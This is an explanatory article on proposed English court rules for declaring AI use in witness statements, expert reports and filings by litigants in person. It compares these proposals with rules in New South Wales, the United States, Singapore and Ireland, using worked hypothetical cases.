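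Bond Solon also asked about a solicitor who had insisted on giving an expert a draft report generated by AI. Only 14% of respondents would accept such an instruction. Mr Justice Waksman, who headed the Technology and Construction Court, told the company's 2025 conference that the solicitor had committed a "gross breach of duty", according to the Law Gazette. A declaration would not make such a report acceptable, because the expert would be adopting an opinion that somebody else had obtained from AI.

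### Joanna Smith's advice to declare now

Smith gave her speech urging experts to disclose AI use now at the same conference a year later, on 6 November 2026, eight days after the CJC published its final report. She thought the main risk was that experts would outsource their opinions to AI instead of exercising independent judgement. She also named practical risks, including poor oversight, too little training and a weak understanding of what AI can do. A declaration can reveal some of these problems, but a well-written account of an expert's method does not prove that the expert thought independently. Cross-examination is a better test of that. If Hale cannot explain why the compressor was too small without consulting his report, the judge will have good reason to doubt that the opinion is his.

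Smith recommended that experts confirm, when they receive their instructions, whether they may use AI, because intellectual property, data protection or professional regulation might prevent it. If the instructions do not mention AI, experts should discuss their plans with the solicitor. This advice could prevent more trouble than the declaration, because Mill Lane's solicitor could object before Hale uploaded anything.

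Her warning about cross-examination extended to tools that "directly or even indirectly" influenced the evidence. Until the rule committee settles the wording, a cautious expert should record indirect uses, such as literature searches, and mention any that could have affected the conclusion.

### The response from expert bodies

The Academy of Experts' *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out in January, before the CJC's consultation opened. It advises experts to be slow to conclude that they are not using AI, and to investigate any program that analyses images or speech, generates new content or otherwise seems sophisticated. By this standard, many of the 80% who told Bond Solon that they had not used AI might need to check again.

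The guidance divides uses of AI into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited ones, according to New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026). The CJC preferred not to ban any use by experts. The two approaches are compatible because a professional body can set stricter standards for its members than the court does. On the Academy's page for the guidance, Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, strongly recommended that all expert witnesses read it.

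EWI has focused on practical lessons, as in *Why you must verify AI generated content in your expert report*. Williams (2025) warned surveyors on the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors website that AI is fallible and that using it correctly is a skill in itself. All this advice supports greater care and openness, but experts can largely choose whether to follow it. The CJC's declaration would apply to every expert in a civil case, including those who belong to no professional body.

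### Cost, confidentiality and privilege

Declarations will add to the cost of expert evidence. Bond Solon found that experts working in the civil courts charged an average of £253.73 an hour for writing reports. At that rate, a declaration that takes half an hour would cost about £127, and four hours of answering questions about it would cost just over £1,000. These amounts are small in Mill Lane's £240,000 claim, but large in a claim for £5,000. The CJC's test limits the cost by excluding uses that do not affect the substance, and judges can refuse disproportionate questions. AI may also save more of the expert's time than the declaration takes.

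Honest experts may also face hostile questions that dishonest ones avoid, which is unfair. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered an American lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create a report. Judges can reduce this unfairness by criticising undisclosed use more severely than use that an expert has explained and checked.

Confidentiality is a stronger argument against careless AI use than against declaring AI use. If Hale uploads Calder's design drawings to a public chatbot, he may reveal trade secrets and break the rule that parties may generally use disclosed documents only for the case. A declaration would show that he had uploaded them. It can describe the kind of data and how Hale analysed it without reproducing the drawings.

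Legal privilege is more difficult, because draft reports and an expert's discussions with the solicitor are usually privileged, and experts may worry that describing their use of AI will give the other side access to their prompts. Rule 35.10 offers a model. It requires experts to summarise their important instructions, which are not privileged, but the court will not normally order them to produce the underlying documents unless it has reasonable grounds to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete. The rule committee could treat prompts in the same way. Calder would then get a description of Hale's method, but would need a good reason to ask for more.

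### Methods that an expert cannot explain

Some AI tools give results that the expert cannot explain or reproduce. In the New York case *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert on the duties of trustees used Copilot to cross-check financial calculations. Sean Mosby of EWI reported that the expert could not remember the prompts, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it produced its answers. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different figures.

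Mosby advised experts to use an AI tool only if they can explain how it works and how it generated the results, and to rely only on results they can fully replicate. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of large language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain why a model produces a particular answer. The advice may be too strict. A doctor can rely on a scanner without being able to explain all its electronics, because other people have tested how often it is wrong.

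Experts could test an AI tool in a similar way. Hale might try his model on temperature logs from 50 cold stores whose faults engineers had already identified. If it found the right fault in 46 of them, he could report an error rate of 8% and explain how those cold stores differed from Mill Lane's. Calder's expert could then challenge the test, even though neither expert could explain everything that happened inside the model. If Hale couldn't check the result with such a test or in some other way, he should leave it out of his report.

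## What does the report say about people without a lawyer?

The working group proposed no rule specifically for litigants in person. It recommended that the CJC work with the rule committee to consider their use of AI urgently. The proposed declaration for witnesses of fact could still apply to them, because they usually give evidence in their own cases.

### Why the group left them out

The group examined lawyers' use of AI. In February, the Civil Justice Council explained that AI use by litigants in person needed "a different focus" because no professional regulation applies to them.

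The CJC had added experts' own use of AI to the terms of reference at the group's request. The group could have made the same request for litigants in person, but the task would have been much larger. An expert writes one kind of document and already has duties under the Civil Procedure Rules, while a litigant in person may write every document on their side of the case, often with no training and nobody to check the work.

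Respondents to the consultation still asked for guidance, according to Legal Futures, which did not give their reasons. Lawyers probably wanted it because a solicitor has to look for every case that a litigant in person on the other side cites, and the solicitor's client pays for the search even when the cases don't exist.

Published accounts of the recommendation differ slightly. According to Local Government Lawyer, the report recommends that the CJC and the rule committee urgently consider introducing guidance. In Carolino's broader account, the CJC would address the whole approach to AI use by litigants in person, and the committee would revise the practice direction in light of the CJC's recommendations. If Carolino is right, the later work could lead to binding rules as well as guidance.

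### Would the witness declaration still reach them?

Suppose Leon Marsh, a self-employed decorator, sues a landlord for £3,200 in unpaid bills. The landlord says the paint began to peel within a month. Marsh has no lawyer and uses a free chatbot to write his claim and witness statement.

Marsh saw the walls and spoke to the landlord, so he is a witness of fact as well as a party. The reported exception covers only statements that legal representatives prepare and sign, so it would not help him. Under the reported wording, he would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of his statement, which he could not honestly do. But the group had excluded AI use by litigants in person from its work, so it may not have intended this result.

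The answer could also depend on where the rule committee puts the declaration. Marsh's case would normally be a small claim, the category for most disputes worth up to £10,000. Rule 27.2 of the Civil Procedure Rules excludes small claims from almost all of Part 32, which contains the general rules on witness statements. The declaration would therefore probably not apply to Marsh if the committee only added it to Part 32, but it would if the committee put it in a separate practice direction covering every civil case.

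Judges can also hear small claims informally and may treat Marsh's claim form as part of his evidence. Nobody has proposed an AI declaration for that form, so he could be free to use an AI-written account of his conversation with the landlord in one document but not the other. The committee should say whether the declaration applies to litigants in person, since Marsh is unlikely to work it out from the structure of the rules.

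### Why a rule is difficult to write

Litigants in person must not knowingly mislead the court, but no professional code binds them. The Civil Justice Council pointed out in February that even a scrupulous person without legal training can get the law wrong, with or without AI.

The judges' own AI guidance says chatbots may be the only advice or assistance some litigants receive. It also warns that litigants rarely have the skills to check legal information from a chatbot and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. If Marsh's chatbot gives him six cases about defective workmanship, he may not know that the National Archives has a free database of judgments. Even if he finds the cases there, he still has to read them and work out whether they support him, which is much harder than confirming they exist.

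A strict rule could do the most harm to people who have no alternative to AI. In February the group thought it undesirable to discourage litigants in person from using AI, because AI could improve their access to justice. It expected many of them to use AI without understanding the risks and without intending to mislead anyone.

In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the Supreme Court held that judges may make allowances for litigants in person when managing cases and conducting hearings, but should not usually apply a lower standard of compliance with the rules. Barton lost his claim because he had emailed the claim form without first checking that the other side's solicitors would accept it by email. A litigant in person who overlooked a compulsory AI declaration could face a similar argument.

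Sir Colin Birss has also raised concerns beyond accuracy: confidentiality, legal privilege and the possibility that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity, according to Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*. In civil cases, an adult who lacks the capacity to conduct proceedings needs a litigation friend, someone who makes decisions about the case on their behalf. Confused letters can alert a judge to a lack of capacity, but a chatbot would make them orderly.

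### Figures and impressions

There is little data on how litigants in person use AI in the civil courts. They account for most of the false citations in Matthew Lee's tracker, but this does not prove that they are more careless than lawyers. Many people represent themselves in the tribunals where most of those cases arose, and nobody knows how many accurate documents they produced with AI.

Official statistics on County Court claims would not show whether AI encourages people to sue either. If claims rose after chatbots became popular, AI could be a cause, but so could changes in court fees, the economy or the decisions of companies that sue for thousands of debts at a time.

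Judges' impressions are more detailed. Birss told a conference of legal regulators in autumn 2026 that litigants in person who used AI often explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points than they would have without it. He thought that a lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many of these people would never see one. Rose also said judges were struggling to cope with AI-drafted claims, and mentioned a litigant in person who had filed a 300-page skeleton argument. Birss is well placed to comment, but senior judges do not see a representative sample of small claims, and a 300-page document is newsworthy because it is unusual.

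In remarks reproduced by EIN, an immigration law information service, Sir Geoffrey Vos compared AI to a chain saw or a helicopter, useful in the right hands and "super-dangerous" in the wrong ones. The comparison is an awkward fit for litigants without a lawyer, who may have to choose between using AI badly and having no help at all.

AI could increase judges' workload, and could reduce it only if it made documents easier to read. Suppose a court receives 1,000 claims a year from litigants in person and a judge spends 30 minutes reading each one, or 500 hours in total. If AI brings in another 100 claims and makes every claim take 45 minutes to read, the total rises to 825 hours. If it brings in the same 100 claims but cuts the reading time to 25 minutes each, the total falls to about 458 hours.

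Even good workload figures would not show whether AI helps litigants. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported on a review which found that the justice system measured AI's performance only by operational efficiency, not by whether it helped people deal with their legal issues. If a chatbot persuaded Marsh to drop a good argument, a court might decide his claim faster, and the efficiency figures would improve.

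AI advice may also change how people behave in a dispute. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report's warning that litigants' use of AI could undermine efforts to de-escalate family disputes. Similarly, in a civil case, Marsh might refuse a sensible settlement offer of £2,500 from the landlord if his chatbot told him that he had a very strong claim. The warning identifies a risk worth studying but does not establish how often it happens.

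The CJC could start to fill these gaps before recommending rules. It could ask a few hundred people without a lawyer what tools they used, have judges rate the clarity of their documents without knowing which tools were used, and compare how the cases ended. This would be better evidence than an unusually long skeleton argument, though people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so AI might not be the cause of any differences found.

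### How courts have treated false citations

Courts and tribunals usually respond more gently to a false citation when a litigant in person files it. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed to the First-tier Tribunal against a penalty for failing to notify the tax authority of a capital gains tax liability. She argued that her mental health or her ignorance of the law gave her a reasonable excuse, and cited nine decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly succeeded with similar arguments, but none of the decisions existed.

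Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had given her the cases. The tribunal found that AI had generated them, but accepted that she did not know they were false or how to check them. It dismissed her appeal because she had no reasonable excuse under the genuine law, and did not treat the false cases as misconduct deserving a further penalty. HMRC had looked for all nine cases, and the tribunal still emphasised that invented cases waste time and public money.

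The High Court came closer to punishing litigants in person in *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), an appeal in which they relied on a case that did not exist. Mr Justice Kerr narrowly decided against contempt proceedings. He doubted that a judge could be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that the litigants had known the case was fake.

Harber's admission of not knowing how to check a citation was a reason for leniency, but a lawyer who said the same would be admitting incompetence and could expect a referral to a regulator. Judges also have fewer powers over litigants in person, because they cannot refer them to a professional regulator or make a wasted costs order against them. Judges can still order litigants in person to pay the other side's costs, strike out their claims and, where someone has knowingly deceived the court, start contempt proceedings.

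These penalties can be harsher for a litigant in person than for a represented party. If a judge strikes out a claim because of a lawyer's misconduct, the client may be able to sue the lawyer. Marsh would have nobody to sue except perhaps the company behind the chatbot, whose terms of use would probably include a warning to check its answers.

### Plain-language guidance

Guidance would be the cheapest option. The CJC would have to write it, test it on people with no legal training and update it as the tools changed. The courts could print it on claim forms and show it to people who start a claim online.

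The guidance would mainly help honest litigants who are willing to read it. The most useful advice might be that they often do not need to cite cases. Marsh's claim depends on what he agreed to do, what he did and why the paint peeled. A chatbot may give him six precedents because legal documents usually contain them, but he would do better to send the judge his photographs, invoices and messages. The guidance could also tell him to write down what he remembers before he asks AI for help. This would protect his evidence and give him a record to compare with the finished statement.

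Many people without a lawyer will not read the guidance, or will ask a chatbot to summarise it. Before *Ayinde*, lawyers ignored similar warnings even though they risked their careers.

### A declaration of AI use

A declaration would take a litigant only a minute or two to complete and could alert the judge and the other side to possible mistakes. The Civil Justice Council reached no conclusion on the idea in February.

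As with lawyers, the warning would become less useful as more litigants used AI. A declaration would also miss cases like Harber's. She said the false decisions came from a friend, so she might have declared in good faith that she had not used AI.

A duty to declare AI use would mainly burden the people who complied. Marsh might avoid a chatbot that could have helped him because he feared the judge would distrust him, while a less careful litigant might leave the box blank. The landlord's solicitor could then argue about the blank box, and the judge would have to spend time on it or decide how severely to punish the mistake. Some American courts have imposed such duties on people without lawyers, but the argument for them is weak in a £3,200 claim.

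A better question for the form would be whether the litigant had found and read every case they cited. Marsh could answer it without knowing which of his programs contained AI. He would also learn from it, when it mattered, that he was supposed to look the cases up.

### A page limit

Birss has suggested allowing litigants in person perhaps five pages to explain their cases, with as many exhibits as they want. He called this an "incredibly simple" solution and noted that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already have page limits.

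Judges and opponents would save the most time. At two minutes a page, a 300-page argument takes ten hours to read and a five-page one takes ten minutes. The page limit would take little work to introduce, although the rule committee would have to specify a type size and line spacing. The court would not have to ask whether anyone had used AI, and Marsh could use a chatbot to shorten his account as well as to expand it.

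Lower courts already have some experience of short forms. Money Claim Online, a long-running government service for starting claims, gave people only 1,080 characters to describe their case on the form, though they could send fuller particulars separately. Allowing separate particulars would undermine a page limit, and so would allowing unlimited exhibits. A litigant who could not fit an argument into five pages might attach another 50 as an exhibit. The committee could prevent this by limiting exhibits to existing evidence, such as contracts and photographs.

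Some people would find the limit hard to meet. Selecting the important facts is a legal skill, and a chatbot might leave out the one that would have won the case. Judges would need the power to allow extra pages, especially for disabled litigants and complicated disputes. A page limit is a good answer to the problem of length, but the CJC should not expect it to improve accuracy, since Marsh could easily fit ten false citations into five pages.

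### Tools provided by the courts

The courts could offer their own AI assistant, based on current rules and genuine judgments. This would help people who cannot afford a specialist product. In November a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover £1,488 for a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). The decision suggests that judges can regard AI as a legitimate expense in a case. But the subscription would cost Marsh almost half the value of his claim, and the winner of a small claim usually recovers very little in legal costs.

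An official assistant would be the most expensive option by far, because the courts would have to build it, test it, update it and correct its mistakes. Litigants would trust it more than an ordinary chatbot because it came from the court. It would also raise a question of fairness. If it told Marsh and the landlord that each had a strong case, both might complain that the court had misled them. If it refused to discuss the strength of a case, many people would go back to ChatGPT.

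A citation checker would be much simpler. When Marsh filed a document online, the software could look up each case reference in the National Archives database and show him any that were missing or belonged to a different case. He could then correct them before the landlord's solicitor spent any money. The checker would not detect when a genuine case didn't support his argument, and it would have to allow for gaps in the database, especially among older judgments. But it would work equally well on documents from lawyers, and nobody would have to admit to using AI.

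### Questions from the judge

Under existing guidance, if a chatbot seems to have helped prepare a litigant's document, judges may ask about it and about what checks the litigant made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for what they put before the court. The CJC quoted this part of the guidance in its interim report.

This option needs no new rule and takes a few minutes of a hearing. It particularly suits people who have made an honest mistake, because the judge can explain the problem and let them withdraw the false citation. A judge can also ask Marsh to describe in his own words what the landlord said. His answer may show whether the statement reflects his memory or he needs more support to take part.

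The approach depends on the judge noticing a problem, and fluent text is not reliable evidence of AI use. It also depends on a hearing, but most County Court claims end without a trial, and the rule committee has consulted on deciding more small claims from the documents alone. If Marsh's case were decided that way, the judge would have to send him written questions, and he could ask the chatbot to answer them.

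Plain-language guidance and questions from judges would therefore be a sensible start, because they are cheap and do not penalise people for using the only help they have. A citation checker would do more to keep invented cases out of court, and a page limit would deal with long documents whether or not AI had written them. The case for a compulsory declaration is weaker, because the litigants most likely to cause trouble are also the most likely to ignore the requirement.

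### What has happened since October

In their accounts of the final report, Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino mention no deadline for the CJC's work on litigants in person and no new working group to do it. The page limit may be introduced sooner. Birss said of it, "I propose to do it", and as Master of the Rolls he is now well placed to try. He suggested the limit before the CJC published its report, so he may not wait for the council's further work.

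According to Carolino, the rule committee would revise the practice direction after the CJC had dealt with litigants in person, so the first version could come into force with nothing written for them. Unless that version exempts them, people like Marsh could have to sign the witness declaration before anyone has published guidance explaining what it means.

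## What do courts in other countries require?

In New South Wales, witnesses must state that generative AI did not produce their evidence, and most experts need the court's permission before using generative AI. Some American courts make lawyers disclose AI use in written arguments, a requirement the CJC decided against. In Singapore, people have to declare AI use only if the court asks.

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council said it had taken only "a very brief look" at foreign practice. It found no clear international consensus and decided that a full review would not be the best use of the working group's limited resources. Its examples show possible kinds of rules, but the group did not examine how well those rules worked.

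### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales regulates AI through Practice Note SC Gen 23. Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued it on 21 November 2024 and replaced it on 28 January 2025 with a revised version that took effect on 3 February. The CJC's interim report wrongly dated the note to January 2026. The state's District Court adopted the same text in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), and the Local Court did so in its *Practice Note* from 12 January 2026.

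The text may soon change. Bell's *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025) invited lawyers to comment on the text by 18 December 2025. On 9 June 2026, the list of Australian court rules in UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described it as under review. No replacement appears to have been issued, so the January 2025 version is probably current.

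The note forbids using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. The document must state that AI was not used in any of these ways. The CJC's February proposal used almost the same list of verbs, which the group probably took from New South Wales. The CJC's October test, "generated or influenced", has no equivalent in the note.

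The New South Wales rule also permits AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. Mill Lane's solicitor could probably use AI to list topics for Priya Nair's interview under that rule. Under the English wording, it is unclear whether Nair could then sign her declaration. An exception for preparation would reassure English lawyers, but it might protect a solicitor who used AI to write leading questions.

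The note's definition of generative AI excludes translation software and legal research software that searches legislation, judgments and legal books, which settles two points that the CJC found difficult. But the note lists several products made for lawyers as examples of generative AI, so lawyers may still have to work out which function of a product they used.

An author who has used generative AI for written submissions must confirm in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author must similarly confirm references to the evidence, and cannot rely solely on another generative AI tool to check them. Authors do not have to name the tool they used, but including the confirmation shows that they used AI, because only AI users must include it.

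The CJC thought New South Wales appeared to require a statement about AI in pleadings too, but the note's paragraphs on disclosure and verification do not mention pleadings.

The strictest rule applies to experts, who need the court's permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. The application must describe the proposed use and its benefit, identify the program and version, and list the documents the expert wants to submit to it. If the court agrees, the expert must disclose which parts of the report drew on AI and normally attach a record of the prompts and settings. In certain professional negligence and workplace injury claims, the party instead uses the first directions hearing, where the court plans the case, to ask for permission to rely on a report prepared with AI.

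In New South Wales, Owen Hale would therefore have to apply for the court's permission before giving Mill Lane's temperature logs to an AI model. Under the English proposal, he could analyse them without applying and explain his method in the report. The New South Wales procedure would let Calder object before Hale uploaded its design drawings, but both sides would have to pay for an application even if nobody objected.

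The note also bars anyone from entering documents that another party had to disclose into a generative AI program unless the person responsible is satisfied that the program will keep them confidential, use them only for that case and not train on them. Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer reported no similar recommendation in England.

### The United States

American federal courts can make local rules, and individual judges can add requirements for their own cases. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) introduced a disclosure rule for briefs, the American equivalent of skeleton arguments, from 3 September 2024. A party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must say so on the first page under a specific heading. The judge can then order the party to identify the passages prepared using AI.

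The rule does not apply to every document. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reported the case of a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a credit union. The judge decided that he could not have broken the rule by using AI to write his complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's claim.

Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania went much further on 15 May 2025. Magistrate judges handle many of the procedural stages of federal cases and can try some civil cases if the parties agree. Arteaga's order covers any paper that a lawyer or unrepresented party files in a case assigned to that judge. Anyone who has used generative AI must:

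- disclose that they used it;
- identify exactly which passages contain AI-generated content;
- name the tool and explain how they used it;
- certify that they have checked every citation to the law or the case record.

If Calder's barrister had used AI to draft the argument about the liability clause, the Texas rule would require one line on the first page. Arteaga's order would require the barrister to mark the passages AI drafted, which could be difficult after several rounds of editing. The certificate would be easier to give, and it would be more useful to Mill Lane because it covers every citation, including those the barrister found without AI.

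Kai Scott, another judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, requires less. Scott's standing order on AI applies only if AI helped with a legal citation. The lawyer must then name the program and certify the citations. A lawyer with one case before each judge could have to follow different rules in the same court. A single English practice direction would avoid that problem.

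The American rules can also change quickly. Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order* reported that an Illinois judge had withdrawn an AI order after almost a year because it was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome. The Texas rule was still in force in October 2025, when a judge sanctioned a lawyer for breaking it. That rule and Arteaga's order may have changed by December 2026, so anyone filing in either court should check its current requirements.

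Outright bans on AI seem to be rare. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of American court orders had 190 entries under disclosure or verification requirements and 479 that suggested caution, but only five that prohibited AI. These figures are counts of entries in one firm's collection, not of courts.

### Singapore

The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) took effect on 1 October 2024 and also applies in the lower courts and the family courts. Court users do not have to announce that they have used AI, but the court may ask those who did to declare that they followed the guide.

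Singapore's guide allows more use of AI in drafting evidence than the English proposal does. According to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore introduces AI court rules*, AI may produce the first draft of a witness statement but may not generate or alter evidence. Nair's solicitor could ask an AI model to draft her statement from the transcript of her interview. In England, Nair could not then sign the declaration. Singapore's distinction between drafting a statement and generating evidence depends on someone carefully checking the draft against what she said.

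People without lawyers have to follow the guide too. Leon Marsh, the decorator who used a chatbot for his £3,200 claim, would not have to mention the chatbot unless the court asked. Singapore Courts' *Can I use generative AI like ChatGPT to prepare my court documents* also gives the public a short answer to exactly his question, in a format the CJC could easily copy.

### New rules in Ireland and Northern Ireland

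Ireland adopted a witness declaration before the CJC finished its report. In *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Courts Service of Ireland announced one direction for the High Court, HC 142, and another for the Court of Appeal, both effective from 1 September 2026. According to McNicholas's *AI in High Court Documents* (2026), they followed a Court of Appeal case in which AI-generated submissions cited nonexistent authorities.

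The Dublin Solicitors' Bar Association's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026) gives the wording of the witness's declaration. Unless the court directs otherwise, every High Court affidavit and witness statement must include a declaration near the beginning that generative AI did not generate its "substantive content". The declaration specifically covers rephrasing, so an Irish witness could not argue, as Nair might in England, that AI had only tidied a sentence and left its substance alone. The association also warned that an affidavit changed after swearing may have to be sworn again.

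Practice direction HC 142 has a separate declaration for experts. For other documents, people must disclose AI use if the court directs them to (Irish Legal News, *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts*, 2026). HC 142 also covers litigants in person (Curran and Clifford, 2026).

Northern Ireland, which has its own courts and rules, took a different approach less than four weeks after the CJC's final report. Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI* reported that a new practice direction will apply to civil cases from 6 January 2027. Under the direction, everyone who relies on AI-assisted material must check it independently, and checking it with another AI system is not enough. The article mentioned no automatic declaration, even for witnesses, but a judge can order a party, witness, expert or lawyer to disclose whether and how much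 they used AI and whether anyone checked the result.

A witness like Nair could answer these factual questions, but a judge first needs some reason to ask them.

### The rules compared

The table covers the main duties. "On request" means the court can require the information in a particular case. The English entries describe recommendations, while the others describe rules that courts have issued.

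| Court | Document | Who declares or certifies | Must they name the tool? | Is permission needed? | Are unrepresented parties covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Lawyers' written arguments | Nobody | No | No | Undecided |
| England and Wales | Witness statements | The witness | Not reported | No | Unclear |
| England and Wales | Expert reports | The expert, if AI affected the substance | Perhaps in exceptional cases | No | Unclear |
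| New South Wales | Written submissions | The author, if they used AI | No | No | Yes |
| New South Wales | Affidavits and witness statements | The witness, in the document | Only when seeking permission | Only for AI-generated attachments, in exceptional cases | Yes |
| New South Wales | Expert reports | The expert, if they used AI | Yes, with the version | Yes | Yes |
| Northern District of Texas | Briefs | The party filing, if it used AI | No | No | Yes |
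| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | All papers filed | The lawyer or unrepresented party, if they used AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | All court documents | The court user, on request | Not in advance | No | Yes |
| Ireland, High Court | Affidavits and witness statements | The witness | No | No | Yes |
| Ireland, High Court | Written submissions | The person presenting them, on request | Not in advance | No | Yes |
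| Northern Ireland | All material in civil cases | The person the judge chooses, on request | Not in advance | No | Yes |

England is the only one of these places where the treatment of litigants in person is still undecided. The other courts included them from the start, which shows that a court can write one set of rules for everyone, though not that unrepresented people understand or follow those rules.

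New South Wales and Ireland also require a declaration from every witness, which gives some support to the CJC's stricter treatment of evidence. There is less support for having no declaration for lawyers. New South Wales also has professional regulators, but it still makes lawyers certify citations in submissions written with AI.

Differences between legal systems also limit the comparison. Witnesses in American trials usually give their main evidence aloud, so American courts may worry more about AI in briefs than in witness statements. American litigants generally pay their own legal costs, while the loser in a larger English case usually pays much of the winner's. An American lawyer who spends a day searching for invented cases may therefore find it harder to recover the cost, which makes an early warning more valuable.

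These courts are also only a small selection. Australia alone has separate AI rules or guidance in five states and in its federal courts, according to the UNSW Centre's list. Queensland's Supreme Court issued a practice direction on the accuracy of references in submissions, which matters whether or not AI was used. A full review might find a better model for England than any in the table.

### Do declarations reduce false citations?

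There is no good evidence yet that these requirements work. No compliance study or before-and-after count appears to have measured this, and the available reports describe individual cases or general trends.

Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reported that fake citations continued as more judges issued orders on AI. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas reported "an increasing number" of filings with AI-generated content that the filers had not checked, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). The court already had a rule on AI and planned to revise it from December 2025. Lawyers were also using AI more and judges had become better at spotting it, so the rule may still have prevented some mistakes.

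The best-documented example of enforcement is *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), in which Judge Ed Kinkeade of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that the plaintiff's lawyer had used generative AI in a court filing without disclosing it. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) noted that the sanction was not for fake citations. The case shows that a disclosure rule gives a judge a clear breach to punish. But lawyers can still ignore the rule, and nobody knows how many others have done so without getting caught.

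If 1% of filings contained a false citation and requiring a declaration halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 filings from before the rule and 4,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would also need to compare similar courts without the rule, because better AI models or wider publicity could reduce mistakes everywhere.

Researchers could compare how false citations changed in New South Wales's District Court and Local Court during the almost one year when only the District Court had adopted the practice note, though the two courts hear different kinds of case. England could run a better test by checking the citations in a random sample of civil filings now, before any practice direction takes effect, and again a year after one does.
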